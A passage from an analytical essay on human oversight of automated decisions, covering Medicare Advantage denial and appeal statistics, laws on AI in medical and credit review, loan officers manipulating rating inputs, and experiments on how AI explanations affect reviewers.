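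According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), in September the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. UnitedHealth Group then filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), in which it admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial and denies every allegation it does not expressly admit. At that point the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet represent other members.

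### Why appeals are hard to interpret

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the plaintiffs base this on the share of appealed denials that were overturned, and they also say only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At that rate, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals, and nobody can infer from those two how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

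The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) provides better figures, based on requests from June 2024. The sample covered 19 companies with 29.3 million members, or about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for professionals in nursing home care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that the companies denied 12 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the companies reversed 95 percent of the denials appealed.

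Out of 1,000 requests, the companies would have denied 120. About 22 patients would have appealed and 21 would have won, leaving 98 denials that nobody challenged. If u is the share of unchallenged denials that the companies would also have reversed on appeal, then

share of all denials reversible on appeal = 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82 × u

The total would be 17 percent if none of the unchallenged denials were reversible and 99 percent if all of them were. The 95 percent figure is compatible with any total in between.

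Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so u is probably below 95 percent. An appeal may include a therapist's note that the first reviewer never saw, or the insurer may give in because fighting costs more than paying. So a high reversal rate does not prove that the first reviewers judged badly on the information they had.

It is still a bad sign, because the insurers were reversing their own decisions almost every time. Missing documents would only partly excuse the original denials, since a reviewer could ask for a missing note before refusing care, as Marta did with the tenancy agreement. HHS OIG concludes that some patients were initially denied medically necessary care, which seems fair. It is also concerned about the denials that were never challenged, but does not claim to know how many were wrong.

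Who chooses to appeal doesn't skew a random sample of denials. The inspector general's office used such a sample for a 2022 report, in which doctors re-examined denied requests from one week in June 2019 and found that 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. That sample covered many kinds of care and came from an earlier period, so it can't be compared directly with the nursing facility figures. But it does show that the share of appealed denials that are overturned can be far from the share of all denials that are wrong.

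Reversal rates for other kinds of care are lower. In the inspector general's companion report, the companies reversed 36 percent of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation, according to MedCity News (2026). Some rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 percent, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). Overall, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, HEALTH CARE un-covered reports. Patients appealed about 12 percent of those denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. The number of decisions rose to nearly 53 million in 2024, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation.

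naviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests in the June 2024 sample. It denied 14 percent of them, compared with 11 percent at companies that did the work themselves, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials on appeal. Critics have treated this as evidence against nH Predict. But according to UnitedHealth Group, coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023, a year before these requests. The company also says naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals, and the magistrate judge accepted its evidence on this. Yet MedCity News reports that UnitedHealth denied 66 percent of requests for the first and 71 percent for the second. If the company's account is accurate, these figures raise doubts about its reviews in general, but they are not evidence about the tool.

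### New rules for medical reviewers

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an automated tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. The tool also may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make the decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would plainly break this rule.

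Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review a claim or prior authorisation request before an insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The word "solely" leaves room for a doctor who reads the file only to find support for the recommendation.

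Both laws restrict denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals. That makes sense if the main worry is patients losing care they need, but when approvals are automated, reviewers can't catch payments for useless treatment. Neither law sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per doctor. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers who pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan.

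Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. The professional who reviews a denial must have expertise in the relevant field. In guidance issued that February, the agency that runs Medicare addressed a situation very close to the one alleged against UnitedHealth. Under the guidance, an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition.

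The same agency is now testing automated review in traditional Medicare, where prior authorisation is rare. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and covers a short list of services, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators. Private companies use AI to screen requests, but only an appropriately licensed clinician can refuse one. The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work, so a company can earn more when its clinician refuses a request than when she approves it.

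## Lending: credit scores and loan officers

Health insurers save money when their doctors refuse a claim. Loan officers often have the opposite incentive, because many earn a bonus for the loans they approve.

A lender usually begins with an applicant's income, debts and repayment record. It may buy a score from a credit bureau or calculate its own, then compare the score with a cut-off. Applicants above the cut-off can usually borrow at a rate that depends on their score. Some lenders let an officer approve applicants below it, while others reject them automatically and don't let the officer override the rejection. Lenders eventually learn whether borrowers repaid, which makes officers' decisions easier to evaluate than most, but they don't learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

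### How a model supplies the reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American law against discrimination in lending, entitles a refused applicant to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, but it can take the reasons directly from the factors that lowered the score.

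Suppose a lender requires 200 points. The table compares an invented applicant with the average applicant who only just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repayment record | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Time at current address | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Share of card limits in use | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 155 | 205 | 50 |

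The software picks the largest shortfalls and prints a letter telling the applicant that she uses too much of her available credit and has not lived at her address long enough. The official commentary on Regulation B lists this as an acceptable way to select reasons.

The letter is accurate, because those factors did lose her the most points, and it isn't a rationalisation, because the score did decide the result. In that respect the lender differs from Owen, the invented benefits caseworker, whose reasons misrepresented how he reached his decision. But nobody at the lender judged her individual application. She might have moved because of a fire and run up her card balances while waiting for the insurance payout, and the lender would have sent her the same two reasons even if she had attached the insurer's letter.

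The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) once gave lenders more guidance on this duty. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they had to state specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. A 2023 circular warned lenders against ticking a reason on the CFPB's sample form if it was not the real one.

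The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

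The withdrawal did not change the act or the regulation, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's explanation of how that duty applies to complex models. Neither circular required a person to consider the applicant, so a lender could have complied fully with both without anyone judging the applicant individually.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

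In European law, the question is whether a machine has already made the decision. The leading case began when a German bank refused a loan to a woman identified in court papers as OQ. SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, had given the bank her score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

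The argument that only the bank made a decision mattered because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. If the argument had succeeded, the article would not have applied to SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, Article 22 sets three conditions, and the Court had to find that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

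- There must be a decision about an individual. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score, and TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* notes that this condition caused little difficulty.
- It must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. The German court had reported that a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", so the Court treated the score itself as having that effect.

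Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes a passage in which the Court also worried about a gap in protection. If scoring were only a preparatory step, OQ could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her. The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

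A bank can't avoid this rule just by having an employee sign each refusal. But a high refusal rate among people with low scores doesn't prove that the employee deferred to the score. Like Dane County's commissioners, the bank's officers might have made most of the same decisions without seeing the score, because the file shows the same unpaid debts that the score reflects. The Court relied on the German court's description of the bank's practice and had no experimental evidence. That seems reasonable for a rule meant to protect applicants, who can't find out what an officer would have done without the score, but it is a poor way to measure whether officers exercise judgement.

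According to Michalsons, a law firm, the Court sent OQ's case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permitted this kind of scoring. In 2024, the German government proposed a new provision on scoring that would have barred the use of home addresses and social media data, among other things, but the bill lapsed when the parliamentary term ended early.

### What the applicant can ask to know

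A second case, from Austria, concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused the customer, known as CK, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had good reason to ask why she was refused.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

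The Court suggested that a company might do this by telling the applicant how much the result would have changed with different data. The lender could tell the American applicant in the table that she would have reached 200 points with an average address history and average card use. This is more useful than the two reasons in her letter because it shows how close she came and which entries to check.

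It also resembles a test of individual judgement, but it covers only facts that the model uses. The fire and the delayed insurance payout would still make no difference, however clearly the lender explained the score.

If the company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as an examination in private. A national law can't impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake, and datenschutz notizen concludes that an Austrian provision of this kind conflicts with EU law.

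### Officers who change the inputs

Both rulings concern how a model uses an applicant's data. At many lenders, a loan officer enters that data, so an officer who disagrees with a score can sometimes change it by entering different data.

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 and automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could edit the applicant's details and request a new rating. Applications averaged 1.83 rating attempts each.

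Officers had a reason to try, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary. The bonus depended on the number, size and terms of their loans, but not on whether borrowers repaid. The bank later checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but did not check each loan before granting it.

In one application, an officer entered €23,000 of existing debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The customer got a rating of 12, one notch too low to pass. The officer then raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. Next the officer changed the debts to €19,000, and the rating failed again. The officer then changed the debts back to €10,000 and granted the loan.

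The officer seems to have decided to lend and then entered facts that would produce that result, which is rationalisation through the inputs. The finished file looks better than Owen's because its figures lead to the decision by a fixed formula. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but the researchers could see the earlier ones because one rarely used risk management system had saved them.

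Officers also re-enter data to correct honest mistakes, so Berg and his co-authors checked which first ratings led to extra attempts. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 without lowering officers' sales targets. Before the change, applicants with a first rating of 14, who passed, averaged 2.09 attempts, and those with 15, who failed, averaged 3.23. After it, applicants with a first rating of 11 averaged 1.93 attempts, and those with 12 averaged 2.76. Correcting typing errors would not explain why the jump in attempts moved with the cut-off.

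Loans that took several attempts performed worse than others with the same final rating, which suggests that officers were not mostly correcting mistakes. The table shows the share of loans that defaulted within 12 months.

| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Final rating 14, then the cut-off | 7.09% | 12.15% |
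| All, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Final rating 11, the new cut-off | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The difference mostly disappeared away from the cut-off. Defaults were also higher when officers made their changes quickly and when they lowered the debts or costs recorded for a customer. Lowering these figures is easier than inventing income because an officer can leave out a debt. These patterns are hard to explain if officers were using private knowledge to approve good borrowers whom a crude formula would have rejected. Some may have done so, but the edits as a whole made the ratings less reliable.

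The published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The bank had taken away its loan officers' power to override and could have reported an override rate of zero, but the officers still influenced who got a loan.

A second reviewer can reduce loan defaults. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank that required a risk manager's approval for loans above a set level of risk. Comparing loans on either side of that threshold, he estimated that involving the risk manager cut default rates by more than half. But officers may adapt to being checked. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that officers proposed inflated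 ratings when they needed approval. The approvers expected this and reversed part of the inflation, which presumably put honest officers at a disadvantage.

### Letting lenders adjust the model

Other lenders have tried giving people more discretion openly. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose model scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies could use a slider to change the recommended limit. Credit2B told them to do so when they had private information about a customer.

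The companies already had some discretion, since their lending differed from the recommendation by 62 percent on average. But many needed the Credit2B report to approve credit, and the slider let them change the figure in the report itself. Companies with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations but did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases.

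Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13 percent more among companies with the slider than among those without it. The benefit came almost entirely from private firms with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts, and it made late payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers.

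Lenders with the slider also gained more future orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk from contested customers to win sales, an aim that was not part of the score. Costello and her co-authors could not observe individual motives, and two months is a short time to judge credit. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes this some of the best evidence that people can improve a model's recommendations, and the gains appeared where case-specific information was most likely to exist.

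Whether reviewers improve on a model also depends on what they are shown. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) varied how much information evaluators at a large Asian microloan company had about applicants and whether the model explained its predictions. When evaluators had both extensive information and explanations, their decisions led to significantly fewer defaults than the model's alone, and the gap between men and women narrowed. Neither was enough on its own for evaluators to improve on the model. The researchers think the combination prompted evaluators to reconsider the case and connect new details with ones they had overlooked.

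That result fits the argument that an explanation is most useful to someone who can check it against the facts. An evaluator who learns only that a short job history lowered the score can do little but accept or dismiss it. If she also has the applicant's bank records, she may notice that his income was steady throughout.

A related field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, gave evaluators limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those of people or algorithms alone, by a margin that varied across the four combinations. Evaluators were better at judging when to disagree if the algorithm appeared to contradict itself. Mere differences in how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement, but not to better results. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) presents the experiment as showing the value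 of encouraging officers to question AI. But the experiment varied what evaluators could see, so it offers less support for simply telling them to be sceptical.

### When knowing the borrower helps

Officers do not seem to be better than models at weighing ordinary financial data. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit than those handled by human underwriters and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. So a complicated file isn't by itself a good reason to prefer human judgement, because it may just contain more numbers than a person can weigh consistently.

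In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) found that loan officers used only a few of the financial facts that were useful in his model. They noticed striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow, and took them as a reason to find out more. This is a better use of an officer's time than trying to beat the model's calculations, provided she then asks the borrower about the jump.

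The most detailed recent evidence comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. It used AI alone from 2021 until mid-2023, but after regulators capped interest rates, the model rejected so many applicants that the company brought loan officers back. An officer now sees the model's recommendation, meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and a customer services colleague, and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines about 18,500 of the loans that officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61 percent of them.

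The researchers compared each loan's profit with an estimate of what it would have earned on the model's terms. Officers did slightly better in 52 percent of cases, but some large losses left their average profit below the model's by about half a percent of the loan. The model suggests an amount and an interest rate even when it recommends refusal, and the estimate includes the profit on those terms. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the company would have earned by following the model's refusals. It also leaves out applicants whom the officers turned down.

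In the study, profits were higher when officers' written comments included facts missing from the model's data. One officer noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest, and another described credit from a business partner that didn't appear in the online credit report. Such comments were associated with a gain of about 0.2 to 0.9 percent of the loan, depending on the measure. Officers may have written some of them to justify decisions they had already made, but if all the comments were of that kind, they should not have predicted profit.

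Officers did worse, however, when they had a connection to the borrower or to the colleague who had brought in the application. They also did worse when they were behind their colleagues on approvals or finishing work on a Friday with weekly targets to meet. These circumstances were associated with losses of about 0.6 to 1.1 percent of the loan. A referral from an existing client or an acquaintance was still among the useful kinds of information. Someone else's recommendation can tell an officer something about the borrower, but her own relationship with the borrower also gives her a reason to want the loan approved.

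Officers can have such a reason without knowing the borrower. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a bank that switched some officers from a fixed salary to pay based on how much they lent. These officers approved 31 percent more loans, and the default rate rose by 28 percent. Their recommendations had more influence on the bank's decisions but contained no more information about the borrowers.

In July 2024 the Chinese company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated its officers. Afterwards, facts from outside the model added more to profits, and personal ties did less damage. Pressure to keep up with colleagues did as much harm as before. Complex applications and tiredness did more damage, perhaps because officers now had more to think about in the same half-hour meeting.

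## Experiments on explanations shown to reviewers

At the Asian microloan company, an explanation of the model's prediction helped evaluators only if they also knew a lot about the applicant. Other researchers have given some people a recommendation alone and others the same recommendation with an explanation. In most of these experiments, the explanation made people more likely to agree but no better at telling a right recommendation from a wrong one. Supporters of explanations usually expect more, that a reviewer who can see why a system recommends something will notice when it is wrong.

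### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, and 70 are right. The table shows how a hypothetical reviewer might handle them without an explanation, and how two kinds of explanation might change her decisions.

| | Right ones followed (of 70) | Wrong ones followed (of 30) | Errors caught | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 56 | 18 | 12 | 68 |
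| Explanation that makes her more trusting | 63 | 21 | 9 | 72 |
| Explanation that makes errors easier to spot | 56 | 12 | 18 | 74 |

A reviewer who trusts the system more when shown an explanation makes more correct decisions, because the system is usually right and she agrees with it more often. But she catches fewer of its errors. Her manager could have got the same improvement by telling her to trust the system more. An explanation that helps her judge cases should widen the gap between how often she follows right recommendations and how often she follows wrong ones.

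### GPT-4 as a screener of health projects

MIT Solve, an organisation within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology-based projects that address social problems. Its staff screen out roughly half of the entries before outside judges assess the rest. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 entries picked at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 challenge on health equity. Seventy-two of the screeners worked for MIT Solve or had ties to it, and the other 156 were mostly business undergraduates.

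An entry had to meet five criteria. Three were fairly factual: whether the project had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge and depended on technology. The other two were matters of opinion: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside judge's time.

For each criterion, GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote out some reasoning and then gave a probability that the entry met it. The researchers counted any probability below 75 percent as a fail because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. With this threshold, GPT-4 recommended passing only 20 of the 48.

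Each screener worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale of around 200 words. They could always read the full application, and a clock counted down from two and a half minutes for each one. The table shows how often their 3,002 decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. The two middle rows are calculated from the paper's regression results.

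| GPT-4's recommendation | Not shown | Shown alone | Shown with rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The bare recommendation accounts for 19 of the 21 points by which agreement rose, a much larger effect than the printout had in Dane County. But the commissioners and the PSA already agreed on most cases, whereas the screeners and GPT-4 hardly did. The screeners and GPT-4 would have matched about 46 percent of the time by chance, given how often each passed entries.

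The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, where it raised agreement by a further 12 points. It made no detectable difference for factual rejections, perhaps because screeners already followed most of them, or because they can check the application to see whether, for example, a prototype exists. They can't look up whether an entry is worth a judge's time, so a well-written rationale may be enough to convince them.

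Agreeing more often with GPT-4 was not necessarily a mistake. Lane and colleagues give no error rates, because nobody knows for certain which entries deserved to advance. But MIT Solve judges separately rated the 48 entries on four qualities. If the screeners chose well, the entries they passed should have higher ratings than the ones they rejected. The next table gives the difference in rating points, after the paper's statistical adjustments.

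| Quality | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

By this measure, GPT-4's recommendations helped screeners separate good entries from weak ones, and adding rationales did not help further. The differences between the last two columns are small and go both ways, so they are not good evidence that the rationales did harm. A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), also reports no gain in quality from the rationales and warns that they may lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent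 judgment*, a company blog post about what seems to be a newer version still, reports that the rationales substantially increased wrongful rejections in a comparison with four experts' decisions, but it gives no rates.

Time pressure may partly explain why the rationales did not help. Decision times did not differ detectably between the conditions. At four words a second, a 200-word rationale takes 50 seconds to read, which is a third of the total time. A screener who read it carefully probably spent less time on the application.

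Lane and colleagues also argue that some screeners used the rationales critically. Using mouse clicks as a sign of engagement, they conclude that more engaged screeners were more likely to override factual rejections that came with a rationale. Their figures don't support this. Where GPT-4 had rejected an entry on a factual criterion, screeners who clicked more were less likely to pass it, whether or not they had seen GPT-4's view. The rationale only weakened that tendency, from a coefficient of −0.394 to −0.109. Clicks are also a poor measure of judgement, because a screener might click around an application looking for support for a rejection.

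The recommendations had about the same overall effect on reviewers with ties to MIT Solve as on outsiders. Boussioux said in an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?* that experts examined GPT-4's suggestions more critically but mostly agreed with them in the end.

Like reviewers of benefit claims or university applications, the people screening health projects had a pile of written files, little time and a standard that was partly a matter of opinion. But they could not ring an applicant, as Marta rang the landlord, and nobody lost a home or went to jail because of their decisions. GPT-4 was also stricter than the screeners, who passed 68 percent of entries when they worked alone. Following it mostly meant rejecting more entries, and a lenient system might have led to different mistakes. The study is good evidence of how a written rationale affects someone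 reading quickly, but weaker evidence of how it affects a judge who has the defendant in front of her.

### Persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) could count errors directly because their cases had known answers. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether an adult earned more than a certain amount, and half predicted whether a secondary school student had passed a course. Each participant decided 20 cases, and for each case saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4o was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the task and the wording of the request.

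A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also got an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. People followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The mildly persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive one had a smaller effect. Perhaps its exaggerated language put people off.

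None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right, although Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive language would make people less accurate. They found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. This would explain why accuracy stayed flat, because agreeing more with right and wrong predictions alike would have raised it a little. They had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive. The same goes for their finding that 30 percent of people who saw only the prediction were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with 31 percent of those given a neutral explanation and about 23 percent of those given a persuasive one.

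Participants also found out after every case whether they had been right. Benefits officers rarely find out, so they have less chance to learn that a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong recommendation.

Participants in the previous experiment could add only their own view of the facts behind the prediction, but reviewers matter most when they know something the system does not. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested that situation in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, with 752 participants whose pay depended on their decisions. People who saw the AI's reasoning trusted it more but made less use of what only they knew. The equivalent in the benefit file would be a caseworker who gives the landlord's letter less weight after reading a fluent paragraph about the claimant's moves.

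The microloan experiment suggests the opposite, perhaps because its explanations had different content. An evaluator can compare a list of the facts behind a prediction with the applicant's records. If she gets a finished argument instead, she may feel that someone has already made the comparison.

### Explanations that reveal bias

An explanation might also warn a reviewer that the system discriminates. De-Arteaga, who led the study of wrong scores in Allegheny County, tested this with colleagues at the University of Bayreuth. They trained a system on short biographies to predict whether each person was a teacher or a professor. According to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, the system processed 134,436 biographies. Participants read some of them and decided whether to override the system's recommendations. Some explanations highlighted words relevant to the job, such as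 "research" or "schools", and others highlighted words such as "he" or "she".

Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when the explanation highlighted gender, because they suspected bias. But those overrides were no more accurate than the ones they made when it highlighted words about the job. A system can use a person's gender and still be right about her occupation, so a highlighted "she" is a reason to distrust the system in general but doesn't reliably show that a particular prediction is wrong.

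A list without gendered words can also wrongly reassure a reviewer. A system might have learned to treat "children" as a sign of a teacher mainly because more of the teachers in its data were women. If the explanation highlighted "children", the word would look relevant to the job, so a reviewer who checks only for "he" and "she" would approve the recommendation without noticing that gender had affected it.

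Some reviewers may avoid explanations of an AI's recommendations. In a lending experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) gave participants an AI's predictions of whether borrowers would default. If an explanation revealed that the AI had marked down women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned the lender the most. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations covered only financial factors or when borrowers' demographics were hidden. This suggests that they did not want to learn something that would make them uncomfortable following the AI. If a lender makes explanations optional, its loan officers might rarely look at them.

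In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They asked 48 Americans without specialist training to grant or deny parole from short profiles with photographs. The profiles came from real criminal records, but the researchers rearranged them so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's ethnic bias.

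The researchers measured fairness by the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, and by the same gap for men and women. The average gap was smallest when participants had the chart. But participants decided 8 cases on their own, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart, and the difference in the number of cases could by itself have produced this pattern. One extra right answer for either group creates a gap of 25 points when there are four Black and four white candidates, but only about 6 points when there are sixteen of each.

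The last column of the table gives the average gap that chance would produce for someone who is 60 percent accurate on every group.

| Condition | Cases | Gap by race | Gap by sex | Gap expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

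An unbiased participant would therefore have seemed to become fairer in much the same way. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of cases did not matter, but that result is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. They could settle the question by comparing the same number of decisions from each condition.

When participants denied parole, those who had the chart were also right more often, at 63 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those with the recommendation alone and 45 percent for those without help. Small numbers may have affected this result too. Half of the candidates had reoffended, and participants in every condition were right about 60 percent of the time overall, so even without help their denials should have been right more than half of the time. The 45 percent therefore looks too low, and it may reflect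 participants who denied parole to only one or two people.

The experiment could not have shown that the chart helps people catch errors. The recommendations were wrong half the time by design, and the researchers generated the charts at random, so a chart gave no clue whether a particular recommendation was wrong. Participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it.

### The cost of checking

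Researchers were slow to find out when explanations help because early experiments kept finding little or no benefit. In one of the best-known, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021), explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation but no more accurate, according to Daish and colleagues. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that explanations based on rules or on the factors behind a prediction often add nothing to the prediction alone.

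Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues noticed that the explanations in these experiments saved people no effort in checking the AI's recommendation, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* Some tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, were so easy that people could do them as quickly as they could read an explanation. In the hard tasks, the explanation was often as difficult to follow as the task itself. In their own experiments, Vasconcelos and her colleagues asked people to solve mazes with a simulated AI. They found that explanations could reduce overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

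Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, later argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify whether the recommendation is correct. A highlighted route through a maze does this, because anyone can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall. Most explanations of a risk score do not, because a reviewer can learn exactly how the system weighed a person's record and still not know whether that person will reoffend.

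The idea can be put as a simple rule. Let p be the reviewer's own estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong, B the number of minutes she thinks it would be worth spending to prevent an error, and c the number of minutes a check would take. She checks if

p × B > c

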